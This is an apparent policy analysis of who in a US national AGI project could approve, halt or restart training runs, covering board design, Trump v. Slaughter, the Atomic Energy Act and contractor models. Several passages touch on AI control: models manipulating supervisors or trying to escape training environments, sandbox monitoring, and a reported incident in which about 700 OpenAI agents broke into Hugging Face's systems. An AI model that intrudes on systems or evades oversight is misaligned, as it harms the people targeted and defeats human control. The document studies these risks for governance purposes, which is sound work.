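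Permissions make the division of authority even less clear. Suppose the military wants to connect a model to an outside network for a cyber operation. The executive chooses the operation, but the board must approve the new connection, so a refusal on safety grounds would also block the operation. Officials could try to avoid the vote by calling the connection a strategic use. Whoever classifies the request would then decide whether the board gets to vote, and Hastings-Woodhouse does not assign that job to anyone.

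A workable division of authority would let the board set the conditions under which a model may run, such as which networks it can reach and what monitoring it needs, and let the executive choose any lawful purpose within those conditions. The board could refuse a connection the military wanted if it was unsafe, but not because the board disliked the mission. Some disputes would remain, since members who disliked a mission might judge its risks to be greater than they otherwise would.

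### If nobody can write the safety case

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that it may be impossible to write an honest safety case for a very advanced model. Researchers do not understand models well enough to build full safety cases for systems much more capable than today's, and nobody knows how long the necessary breakthroughs would take. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can easily make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability adds new complexity.

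She replies that the project should keep the standard and accept the pauses that will probably follow. If engineers become able to train a model before they can show that it is safe, the board must refuse approval. She concedes that her rules would in effect delay AGI until the science improves. Her position is consistent, but it means that Congress would be voting for a project that its own board might stop for years.

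Anthropic's experience suggests that such a promise is hard to keep. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, it says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could become less safe. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

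Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a national project with a monopoly at home could apply one set of limits without fear that a less careful American company would overtake it. It would still have to worry about China. She wants a separate intelligence division to study China's real progress, because a false belief that the race is close could push leaders into unnecessary risks. She also wants a plan ready for an American pause. The United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally with verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability, and begin talks on a treaty. China might not believe the evidence, or might treat the pause as a chance to get ahead. She accepts that a treaty would be hard to sustain without verification, and proposes that a national laboratory start developing the technology for it.

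The objection is also weaker for some steps than for others. Engineers who cannot show that a model has good intentions may still be able to show that it cannot do much harm in its current environment. OpenAI takes roughly this approach during training, when it is less sure of a model's behavior. It relies on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed computing environments), and it thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access. The board could approve a training run on such evidence and later refuse to connect the model to the internet. However, OpenAI says a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

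A board under pressure might accept a weaker document rather than refuse approval, and still call it a safety case. Outside review would make this harder. Anthropic thinks the best way to enforce strong safety arguments across the industry is probably to have third parties judge whether they are adequate. Few outsiders could do this for a secret project, but Congress could at least require the board to record each member's reasons and give them to the committees that oversee the project.

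### Forethought's board of governors

A project shared by several countries would need a different kind of board. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which proposes a board of governors made up of national representatives. Their votes would depend on how much of the project their countries own. The United States would have 52 percent.

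Member countries would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10^27 operations. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the run did not make the model meaningfully able to automate AI research. Approving these runs is not on Forethought's list of major decisions, so a simple majority would be enough, and the United States alone could approve or refuse a run. Starting the project's own training runs is not on the list either.

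Under Forethought's proposal, deploying a model and releasing its weights each require two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block either decision alone but would need other countries' support to approve it. The main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Forethought's proposal therefore makes deployment harder to approve than training, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse requires a supermajority before training begins and no vote before public release.

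## Whether a board's refusal could bind the president

If Congress required a board's approval for each large training run, a president who ordered a run without it would break the law. The president might still get around a refusal by dismissing the members who voted no, leaving seats empty, giving the work to an agency the law does not cover, or claiming that a commander in chief needs no approval. *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026, made dismissal by far the easiest of these. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how members of her proposed board would get their seats, but not how they could be removed.

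### The law on removal

Apart from impeachment, the Constitution does not specify how officials can be removed from office. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that President Wilson could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required.

Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* created a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt claimed none of these. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for back pay. The Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power and merely assisted Congress and the courts. Congress later created dozens of agencies with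 similar protection.

The Court began to narrow the exception in 2010. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect an agency's sole director from dismissal, but it left the rule for expert commissions in place. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by giving the Bureau several members. When Hastings-Woodhouse published her proposal in 2025, a multimember board of experts was still the safest design for an independent agency.

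By then Donald Trump had fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them in March 2025 that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the justices ruled against her 6–3. Roberts wrote that a president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises his power, so that the official answers to him and he answers to the voters. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that neither the Constitution nor the delegates who wrote it mentioned a removal power. The majority inferred one from the structure of Article II, which gives the executive power to a single president, and from the debates of the First Congress.

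### Which boards Congress can still protect

The opinion does not discuss a board that approves or refuses the government's own projects, but the new rule would almost certainly cover one. The Supreme Court found executive power in the FTC's authority to write binding rules, decide cases and sue companies. An AGI board would set binding limits on risk and decide, under a statute, whether a federal project could continue. This is arguably closer to the president's own job than policing private business is, because the board would be stopping people who work for him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, expects the agencies that lose their independence to include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is Hastings-Woodhouse's model for binding power.

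After *Slaughter*, Congress may still protect officials from dismissal if they exercise no executive power, and the majority mentions bodies that investigate and report to help Congress legislate. Congress could therefore probably bar the president from dismissing members of a board that inspected the project and reported to Congress, but that board would have no decision right. Congress probably cannot give board members both protection from dismissal and the power to refuse a run.

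The Federal Reserve may be different. On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to keep Fed governor Lisa Cook in office while she challenges her dismissal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. Ballotpedia quotes Roberts's warning that the opposite result would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment". But he tied the Federal Reserve's special position to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control, and an AGI board has no such predecessor.

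Congress might also model the board on a court, with formal hearings on each safety case. The majority left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal. The comparison is weak, since the Tax Court settles disputes between the government and taxpayers, while this board would decide what another part of the government may do.

### What dismissing members would achieve

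In June 2025, before the ruling, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term ran until 2029. The law listed the same three grounds for removal as the FTC's, and Hanson said that Trump had given no cause. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer, which left the Commission with three of its five members, the minimum it legally needs to vote. A board can also lose its quorum without dismissals, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board did under President Biden.

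*Slaughter* lets the president remove a board's members, but it does not eliminate the need for the board's approval. The majority notes that the Court has usually struck down unlawful protections against dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force. A president who fired the members opposed to a training run would still need enough votes from the remaining members or from replacements for those fired.

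The number of replacements the president would need depends on the board's voting rule. The table shows how many the Senate would have to confirm before the board could approve the run, assuming the president dismisses every opponent on a full five-member board and every replacement votes his way.

| Original members in favor | Rule: four of five seats | Rule: two-thirds of those sitting, and at least three votes | Rule: two-thirds of those sitting |
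|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Under the loosest rule, a president with one supporter on the board could fire the other four members and win approval the same day. Requiring at least three votes prevents this, but not if three members already support the run. Only a rule based on the fixed number of seats always gives the Senate a say. Under that rule, vacancies don't help a president who wants a run approved, because an empty seat counts as a vote against it, but they can also hold up a safe project.

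This protection is consistent with *Slaughter*. Roberts wrote that Congress may not make a president keep officials he cannot work with, but that the Senate may decide whether to confirm the people he prefers. The protection would do little if the president's party controlled the Senate and wanted the training run as much as he did.

A president might also get around a refusal by appointing acting board members. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets a president fill many Senate-confirmed posts with acting officials, but it excludes members of boards that govern independent establishments. Hastings-Woodhouse counts her board as part of the project's leadership, so government lawyers could argue that the exclusion does not apply. Congress could prevent this with one sentence prohibiting acting members.

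A president might not have to fire anyone to get approval, because board members who expect to lose their seats if they refuse may approve a doubtful safety case. The Court reasoned in 1935 that an official who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person, a passage Sotomayor quotes in her dissent.

### Moving the work to another agency

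The proposed board would have power over "the project". If the statute didn't define that phrase, a president could ask an intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory to train the model and say the work was not part of the project. The president could also encourage a company to train the model with its own money and computers, then have the government buy access to it.

Congress could instead define the board's authority by the size of the training run. It could, for example, require approval for any run above 10^27 operations that a federal agency conducts, pays for or supplies with computing power. This would cover the weapons laboratory and most contractors. But as algorithms improved, engineers could train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the board would have to keep revising the limit. The board also could not enforce its authority over a secret program it didn't know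 about, so the law would have to require every agency to report its large runs, including classified ones.

The rule would not cover a company acting entirely on its own unless Congress also regulated private training, which would require a much broader law than one governing a federal project.

### The commander in chief's claim

A president could also argue that the Constitution gives him command of the armed forces and that no board can keep a weapon from them. For training, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) weighs against this argument. Harry Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike he thought would cut off military supplies. The Supreme Court ordered him to give them back. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurrence that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

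A training run, like steelmaking, produces something the military may later use. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise, fund and make rules for armies, so a law that sets conditions on building a model has a strong constitutional basis. *Slaughter* weakens Jackson's reasoning slightly, because the only earlier case he cited as an example of a president's power at its "lowest ebb" was *Humphrey's Executor*. But Roberts cites *Youngstown* approvingly as evidence that the president "is not all powerful".

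The president would have a much better case about strategic use, for example if American forces were under attack and the board refused to let a model connect to the network it needed for a counterattack. Even Sotomayor writes that the old rule would not have stopped the Court from protecting a president's ability to carry out his own constitutional duties in war or foreign affairs. Hastings-Woodhouse would leave strategic decisions to the executive, which avoids part of the conflict, but her board would still vote on whether to connect the model.

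In *Myers*, Chief Justice William Howard Taft suggested that Congress might assign a decision so specifically to one officer that the president could not reverse it, although he could dismiss the officer afterward. A statute that named the board as the only body able to approve a run would fit that description, so the president might be unable to overrule the board directly. That limit would matter most under a four-of-five-seats rule, because the president would have to get new members through the Senate instead of signing the approval himself.

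All of this assumes that a court would hear the case in time. Slaughter could sue because she had lost her job. A member of the public would struggle to show that an unapproved training run had harmed them personally, and might never learn of it. Slaughter's case took about fifteen months, and the Court allowed her removal to stand in the meantime. A judge might therefore rule on a training run's legality only after the model was in use.

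### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress faced a similar choice after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act moved the bomb program from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The Commission owned the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that made it. It also ran research programs and licensed the use of atomic energy. This monopoly made it hard for another agency to start a rival program without the Commission's help. A board that only votes on training runs has no comparable control over chips or data centers.

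Congress reserved the main decisions about weapons for the president. The Commission could develop and produce bombs only to the extent that he expressly consented, which he had to do at least once a year. He could order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defense required, and he could authorize the military to make atomic weapons itself. A committee of officers could object to the Commission's decisions on military matters through the secretaries of war and the navy, and if a dispute reached the president, his decision was final.

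The Atomic Energy Commission had no veto over President Truman. In late 1949, three of its five members advised against an urgent program to build the hydrogen bomb. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he had directed the Commission to continue working on it. He could do this without dismissing any commissioners because the law gave him the decision. In 1948 he had refused to give the military custody of the atomic stockpile, but in April 1951, during the Korean War, he ordered the transfer of nine bombs' nuclear components to the Air Force.

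The Act is a good precedent for civilian control of a dangerous technology, but not for giving a board the power to refuse the president. Under a law on the same pattern, the board would keep the model's weights, run the data centers and set safety rules. The president would have to decide expressly each year how much military development to permit and when to transfer a finished model to the armed forces. If most of the board thought the next training run too dangerous, he could still go ahead, as Truman did.

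### Making the money depend on approval

Congress could try to control training without protecting any official from being fired. It could bar federal spending on a run above a certain size until the board certifies the safety case. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not appropriated can face criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, describes control over appropriations as the most notable tool Congress still has to influence a president.

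The certificate is the weak point. If its signers are board members the president can dismiss, he can replace them with people who will sign. The condition would not make the members more independent, but it would make a run without any certificate easier to identify as illegal, and it could apply to every agency at once.

Giving authority over the certificate to someone outside the president's control creates new constitutional problems. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give executive functions to the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, because Congress could remove him. A congressional committee could not hold the veto either, because *INS v. Chadha* (1983) requires Congress to act by passing a law. The Government Accountability Office could still investigate a safety case and publish its opinion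 or report it privately.

Congress could pass a law authorizing each training run, which would avoid the problem of tenure. This is feasible for one or two very large scale-ups a year, and the board could advise Congress before each vote. It would not work for the dozens of permissions a model may need after training. Members would also have to vote on a classified program that most knew little about, and a leader in either chamber could delay a safe run to win an unrelated concession.

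Withholding money is also a weaker control once the data center exists, because the project may already have paid for the chips, the staff and a long electricity contract, or a company may offer to pay for the run. An effective funding condition would have to cover the use of federal equipment and federal employees' time as well as new spending. The president's lawyers might still claim that another appropriation was available, and the prosecutors who would enforce the penalties work for the president.

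It would be much better to include the condition in the law that creates the project than to add it later. A president would probably veto a later attempt, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to pass it. Gorsuch describes this as a ratchet, because Congress can give power away with a simple majority but may need a supermajority to get it back. It would also be much better to provide money for one year at a time, so that the president has to return to Congress for more. The "multiyear contracting authority" that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended would give up much of this advantage.

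Congress could also bar a replacement from voting on any run that the dismissed member had refused, as in the rule suggested earlier for joint signatories. But the Court might see this as an indirect penalty on the president's removal power.

### The case for letting the president prevail

All these devices assume that a president should not easily bypass the board, and many people would disagree. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* argues that a president cannot carry out his duty to execute the laws unless he controls the officials who do it for him. Roberts makes a similar argument about voters. If one person is in charge, voters know whom to blame when things go badly and can vote him out, whereas they cannot vote out five scientists.

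Gorsuch adds that experts on such boards have often been less neutral than their supporters hoped. FTC commissioner William Humphrey, for example, was a former congressman who had lost a race for the Senate and had close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had hurt. Gorsuch also suspects that policy almost always requires choosing between competing values, even when technical experts make it. The board would make such choices when it set limits on acceptable risk.

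If a hostile government built superintelligence first because the board was cautious, the board's unelected members would have made one of the most important foreign-policy decisions in American history.

Sotomayor replies that government needs continuity and impartial judgment as well as accountability to the president, and that presidents could influence independent agencies even when they could not fire commissioners at will. They often chose the chair, for instance, and influenced the agency's budget. She also points out that elected politicians created these agencies. An AGI board would likewise get its power from a law Congress passed, usually with a president's signature, and Congress could repeal it.

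The argument from elections also depends on voters learning about a training run in time to respond, which secrecy may prevent. If the run led to a permanent loss of control, voters could not correct the mistake by electing someone else, and a president in his second term cannot be reelected. So the democratic case for presidential control is much weaker for an irreversible risk than for ordinary regulation, though it is a good reason to let the president decide on military uses and relations with China.

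Congress could accept part of the objection by letting the president override the board openly. Each override would cover one named run. The president would have to read the board's reasons, sign the override personally, and send both documents to the congressional committees that oversee the project before the run began. Because the president could proceed without replacing the board, members could refuse an unsafe run with less fear of losing their seats. This would not stop a president determined to take the risk, but a short waiting period would give Congress a chance to object, and the engineers, the board and the committees would all know that the president had decided against the board's advice.

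## Who can stop a training run and who can restart it

Under the rules that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, only a supermajority of the board can approve a large training run, but any member of the technical staff can stop one. A mistaken halt wastes computing time, but reviewers can correct it the same day. Nobody can undo a mistaken approval if the resulting model escapes or a spy steals it.

Approving a run and stopping one also require different knowledge. Approval requires weighing evidence from several fields. An engineer who sees a model trying to break out of its training environment knows enough to stop the run, and engineers will usually see such behavior before their leaders do. Leaders may be the first to learn of other dangers, such as a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by American progress, so Hastings-Woodhouse also gives the president the power to halt runs.

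A project can give hundreds of people the power to stop a training run only if it can clear obvious false alarms quickly. Suppose 500 employees have this power, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of raising a false alarm in any week of training. The project would have a false alarm about every two weeks of training. If each one halted the run for an hour, the project would lose about 0.3 percent of its time. If each one required a week of review by the board, it would lose a third.

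### From one engineer to the board

Any employee, regardless of seniority, could start the procedure if they suspected that further training could create an extreme and imminent risk. For example, the model might be pursuing its own goals or becoming persuasive enough to manipulate its supervisors. The employee would tell a designated point of contact, who would halt the training run. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever was on duty would not interact with the model, so that it could not persuade them to let training continue.

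Hastings-Woodhouse wants only one intermediary because pausing a run is technically simple and most of the delay would come from getting permission. The intermediary therefore seems to have no right to refuse, although she does not say so outright.

Within the hour, the internal audit and risk monitoring teams would receive a written justification. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a designated senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, whose offices she does not list. If nobody resolved the concern at a lower level, the board would decide whether to resume training or extend the pause. Engineers would have to present a safety case before training resumed, and she gives resuming training as an example of a decision that should need a supermajority.

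The project would also agree in advance on which capabilities require a halt until it has effective safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse wants tests for abilities that could cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through the design and use of a biological weapon. She thinks work on more capable models should also stop if it becomes clear that researchers cannot develop reliable tests in time.

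*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies when a stopped system may run again.

### Unclear rules for restarting

Two rules in the procedure conflict. The first sends a pause to the board only if nobody resolves the concern at a lower level, so a manager in a hurry might declare a real warning resolved. The second requires a safety case to be presented to the board whenever training resumes, so a false alarm that an engineer withdrew after ten minutes would still lead to a board vote. A reasonable compromise, which is not in the text, would let the audit and risk teams jointly lift a pause in its first few hours and send every longer pause to the board.

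It is also unclear what happens if nobody acts after a run is paused. Hastings-Woodhouse says that pauses of more than an hour should require senior approval. This could mean that the run restarts automatically unless a senior official extends the pause, so a dangerous run could restart because an official missed a phone call. The supermajority rule suggests instead that the run stays stopped until someone with the authority restarts it. This would be much safer, but it would give a minority of the board a lot of power. If restarting took four votes out of five, two members could permanently stop a run that all five had approved.

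The staff procedure covers training runs but does not mention models already in use. The board could halt a deployment, and each safety case must include an emergency plan for internal use, but engineers have no stated right to stop a deployed model. Deployment may be harder to stop than training, because many copies of a model can be working at once. Perez warns that stopping a system of AI agents at one point may leave it active elsewhere. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. An engineer who saw one copy of a model misbehave would probably need the authority to suspend every copy.

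### The president's halt

Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order an immediate halt to any of the project's training runs without anyone else's agreement. She expects the data centers to be disconnected from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch in the White House. The president would have to give the order through the same point of contact the staff use.

One person could therefore block both routes by being asleep, unreachable or disloyal. She wants plans for responding to an attempted power grab inside the project, possibly with an emergency shutdown or the military, but describes no second route for ordinary halts. A backup contact at each data center would be easy to add. The State Department regularly practices delivering urgent intelligence messages within ten minutes, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests similar drills for reports of dangerous capabilities.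 The project could also use these drills to test whether a presidential order to halt reaches the right machine.

The proposal does not make clear who may restart a run that the president has stopped. The statement that the board has final authority to resume appears in the passage on halts by staff. The supermajority rule mentions only "a pause", which could include one the president ordered. If it does, the board could restart a run that the president had stopped to calm a crisis with China, even though the board is meant to stay out of foreign policy. The president could then immediately halt the run again.

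If the president alone could restart the run, he could do so without anyone checking whether it was still safe. Requiring the president to withdraw his objection and the board to confirm the safety case would probably best fit the rest of her proposal. Both this and the conclusion that he could not restart a run that the staff or the board had stopped are inferences, because she gives him a power to halt a run but mentions no power to resume one.

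### Sabotage and pause requests

A spy, or an employee who opposed the whole project, could keep stopping runs and claim to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this but says that requiring senior approval after an hour should limit the damage. She also argues that the project may not have time for a review before it stops a run. Some people think an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but says that nobody has thoroughly rebutted it, and that a point of no return might come even earlier, with very little notice. The most cautious policy would therefore let every employee halt a run immediately and accept some risk of sabotage.

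Her weaker alternative is a pause request. The employee would ask the audit team, the risk team or both to stop the run, and whoever was asked would have to review the request within a short period. Training would presumably continue in the meantime.

Which rule is better depends on how fast the danger develops. If it takes weeks, requests are enough. If it takes minutes, even an immediate halt may come too late, because the employee still has to notice the problem and reach the contact. The authority to halt a run immediately matters most for dangers that develop over a few hours, particularly at night or on a weekend. Nobody can rule out such dangers yet, and an hour's pause does little harm, so this authority seems worth the risk.

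The threat of sabotage also looks manageable. An employee who calls a halt has to contact a senior colleague and soon justify the decision in writing, which would draw attention to a spy. A spy with that much access could do more harm by stealing the weights. A group of employees could take turns calling halts, but a one-hour halt every day would take up only about 4 percent of the project's time. If halts became frequent, the project could restrict employees who had raised several false alarms to requesting halts instead of calling them.

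The bigger problem may be that people stop training runs too rarely. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. An engineer deciding whether to stop an expensive run in front of impatient colleagues may hesitate even more. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a national AGI project to favor people who are less worried about safety, so anyone with the right to halt a run would need strong protection against retaliation.

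### Precedents from factories and airlines

The cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line comes closest to what Hastings-Woodhouse wants. It is more direct than her procedure, because the worker can stop the line without going through a contact. But carmakers have a good idea of what a defect looks like, while AI engineers may have to judge behavior that nobody has seen before.

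Her aviation example supports a weaker claim. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines adopted Crew Resource Management, which trains junior crew members to be assertive. Simulations and real accidents had shown that poor communication, especially from junior staff to their seniors, often leads to crashes. This is good evidence that leaders should listen to junior engineers, but the training does not put junior crew members in charge of the plane.

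Construction and manufacturing companies often have Stop Work Authority programs, under which employees can raise safety concerns and refuse hazardous work without punishment. Federal law does not formally establish these programs, but in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a similar right for workers to refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a right like this would let one contractor stop working but not stop the project. A court might also struggle to decide what counts as a reasonable fear of an AI model. Whirlpool's workers feared for their own lives, whereas an engineer would often fear for people far from the data center. Existing labor law therefore would not give engineers the power to halt a run, and Congress or the project's own rules would have to create that power.

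### Three grounds for halting

Harris and Harris say when a project should be able to stop, but they don't say who could order a halt or lift one. They list three grounds: security data that suggest a serious breach, technical data that indicate superintelligence will be too hard to control under current conditions, and signs that oversight is at serious risk of failing. They want the ability to halt "development", which is broader than a single training run.

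By default, the decision would fall to the project's leaders or the president. If the project also had the three signatories that Harris and Harris suggest, the security leader could stop a run on the first ground and the control leader on the second. Letting any one of the three stop a run and requiring all three to restart it would be consistent with joint approval, but this is an inference from how they would approve runs.

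The third ground, a failure of oversight, has no obvious decision-maker. Oversight might be failing because the project's leaders are abusing their power or because a persuasive model has influenced them, and in either case they are unlikely to report themselves. An inspector general or a congressional committee would be a better choice, provided it could see what was happening inside the project.

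The second ground is hard to apply because "too difficult" has no agreed meaning. Some of the researchers Harris and Harris interviewed think losing control of a superintelligence is so likely that they might say this ground already applies. Harris and Harris are optimistic that researchers can solve the problem well enough for a national project. Unless the founding documents set a test in advance, people will argue about the standard when they need to use it.

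Stopping on the first ground gives a thief time to catch up, but Harris and Harris argue that faster American progress without strong security helps China at least as much as it helps the United States. A country that steals a model's weights wipes out the American lead in pre-training, and may even move ahead, because it also has its own discoveries and has not spent its own budget on that model. If the thief still has access, it could steal a better model after the next training run.

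### A three-month delay

This closely resembles the choice in *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, between delaying the next run by three months because safety measurements are ambiguous and hurrying because China has stolen the weights. Aschenbrenner wants a chain of command serious enough to make such decisions, but he does not say what it should decide. The table shows how the decision would work under each arrangement.

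| Arrangement | Who decides | On whose information | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential command | The president (inferred) | The project's head and the intelligence agencies (inferred) | The president's view prevails (inferred) |
| Joint sign-off | The leaders for strategy, security and control | Their own staff (inferred) and the project's researchers | The run waits, unless a superior intervenes (inferred) |
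| Statutory board | The board, by supermajority | The engineers' safety case and the risk team's estimates | The run waits if too few members approve |

Under presidential command, intelligence officials would probably brief the president on the theft directly, while the safety measurements might reach him through a project head whose main job is to finish the model. The argument for hurrying could therefore sound much clearer to him than the argument for waiting. Advisers who disagreed could object or resign, but they could not stop the run.

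The president could also do things that the other decision-makers could not, such as delaying the run while ordering action against the Chinese project or opening talks. But nothing would require him to wait the full three months. If another alarming report arrived in the third week, he could start the run that day.

Under joint sign-off, all three leaders must agree, so one refusal is enough to delay the run. The control leader would probably refuse until the extra tests were finished, and the strategy leader would probably want to go ahead. The security leader's choice is harder to predict. The theft makes speed more attractive, but a careful security leader would refuse if the thieves still had access.

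Harris and Harris give no rule for a deadlock, so the strategy leader would presumably appeal to the energy secretary or the president. If either official could overrule or replace the control leader, the arrangement would work much like presidential command, except that the project would have a record of the control leader's objection.

The statutory board would have to refuse the run. The delay would last until the engineers could make their safety case, which might take three weeks or two years. The proposal gives the president no right to overrule the board, although he could now try to replace its members.

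Meanwhile, the executive branch would deal with China. Hastings-Woodhouse wants one plan ready for stolen weights and another for an American pause, but does not explain how to combine them. The first involves crisis diplomacy with whoever has the weights, and the second depends on convincing China that the danger is real. The theft might make that easier, since Chinese researchers could run the same safety tests on their stolen copy, but they might also find the results ambiguous and continue.

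All three arrangements depend on accurate intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate her intelligence division from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. For example, they had accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

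In Aschenbrenner's case, the first of the reports' two claims could be true without the second, since China could have the weights but too few chips to do much with them. Harris and Harris point out that even if a rival has the same model, the United States could keep an overall lead by having more computing power to run it. Before giving up the three months, whoever decides should therefore ask how many chips China can use.

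They should also ask the engineers which tests they would run during the delay and which results would change their advice. If the engineers can't answer, the measurements may be just as ambiguous three months later. The president could then decide to take the risk and the three leaders could repeat their argument, but the board would still have to refuse.

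## Decisions left to company leadership

Some proposals would leave companies to build the models while the government paid them, housed their work or supervised it. Executives would keep all decision-making authority not removed by contract or law. Executives at private developers already make training and deployment decisions, so there is more direct evidence about this arrangement than about a statutory board or joint sign-off. In 2026, OpenAI's leaders paused training twice and held back a model.

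### The defense-contractor model

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that the laboratories might work with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture of the big cloud companies, the laboratories and the government. He does not think the government has to nationalize them. He expects the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, much as they made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

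In an ordinary weapons program, the armed service that will use an aircraft sets requirements such as its range. A program office writes these into a contract and controls the money. The contractor's engineers make most of the design choices, and officials review them at set points. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, a contracting officer is responsible for accepting the finished product. The table applies this pattern to an AI project. Its right-hand column is an inference, because Aschenbrenner doesn't work out the comparison.

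| Step | Ordinary weapons program | AI project on the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The armed service | The Defense Department or an intelligence agency |
| Scale-up | The program office, through funding | The program office, if it pays for the data center |
| Engineering choices | The contractor | The company, including when each training run starts |
| Use before delivery | Mostly tests | The company, including for AI research |
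| Acceptance | The contracting officer | The contracting officer, for the government's copy |
| Use after delivery | Military commanders | Military commanders for strategic use, the company for other customers |

The comparison with Boeing is weakest for internal deployment. Boeing cannot use a half-built bomber to design the next one, but an AI company can use a model for research as soon as training ends, perhaps months before an official accepts it. Acceptance protects a buyer from a bad product, but it does little about a product that is dangerous while the seller still has it.

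Aschenbrenner notes that private companies help make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess an assembled one, and he says his own plan is more privatized than any previous program for a weapon of mass destruction. The nuclear rule would be hard to apply to AI because a model has no final assembly step that the government could keep for itself. Whoever trains the model has the working product, so the government would have to own the data center, or at least control access to the weights.

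Defense contracts often include a standard clause that lets the contracting officer order a company to stop work for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. By the end of that period, the officer must cancel the order or terminate the work. If the order expires instead, the contractor has to resume, which would be a dangerous default for a training run. The clause covers only work under the contract, so the company could keep training a model at its own expense. The government has even less control when it buys a commercial product, because it generally needs the seller's written agreement to change the terms.

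In a joint venture, the founding agreement would divide the votes between the government and the companies. Aschenbrenner does not say how many votes the government would have or whether it could veto a training run. By default, the venture's chief executive would choose the training runs and answer to a board on which the companies might outvote the government officials.

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States may want to use some of its lead to work on safety. Rival companies could do this only by coordinating, whereas a single merged laboratory could just wait. But a merger would also leave the government with one supplier, so an official who disliked the laboratory's safety plan could not take the work to another firm. The defense industry has already moved partway in this direction. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, warned contractors to expect deep cuts, and within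 a couple of decades dozens of firms had become five, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

### Hammond's supervised data centers

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond, an economist at the technology think tank, proposes compelling the heads of the top AI companies to join a public-private venture. Project officials in the Department of Energy, or in a civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would oversee the venture.

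Hammond sorts AI development into three tiers. Companies could continue low-risk work on existing models without interference. For somewhat more powerful models, they would have to disclose their plans confidentially, agree to safety testing and outside audits, and keep the weights secret. They could run the largest training runs only in secure, government-owned data centers with no connection to outside networks. There the companies would do their own work "under official oversight" and plan the most powerful models together.

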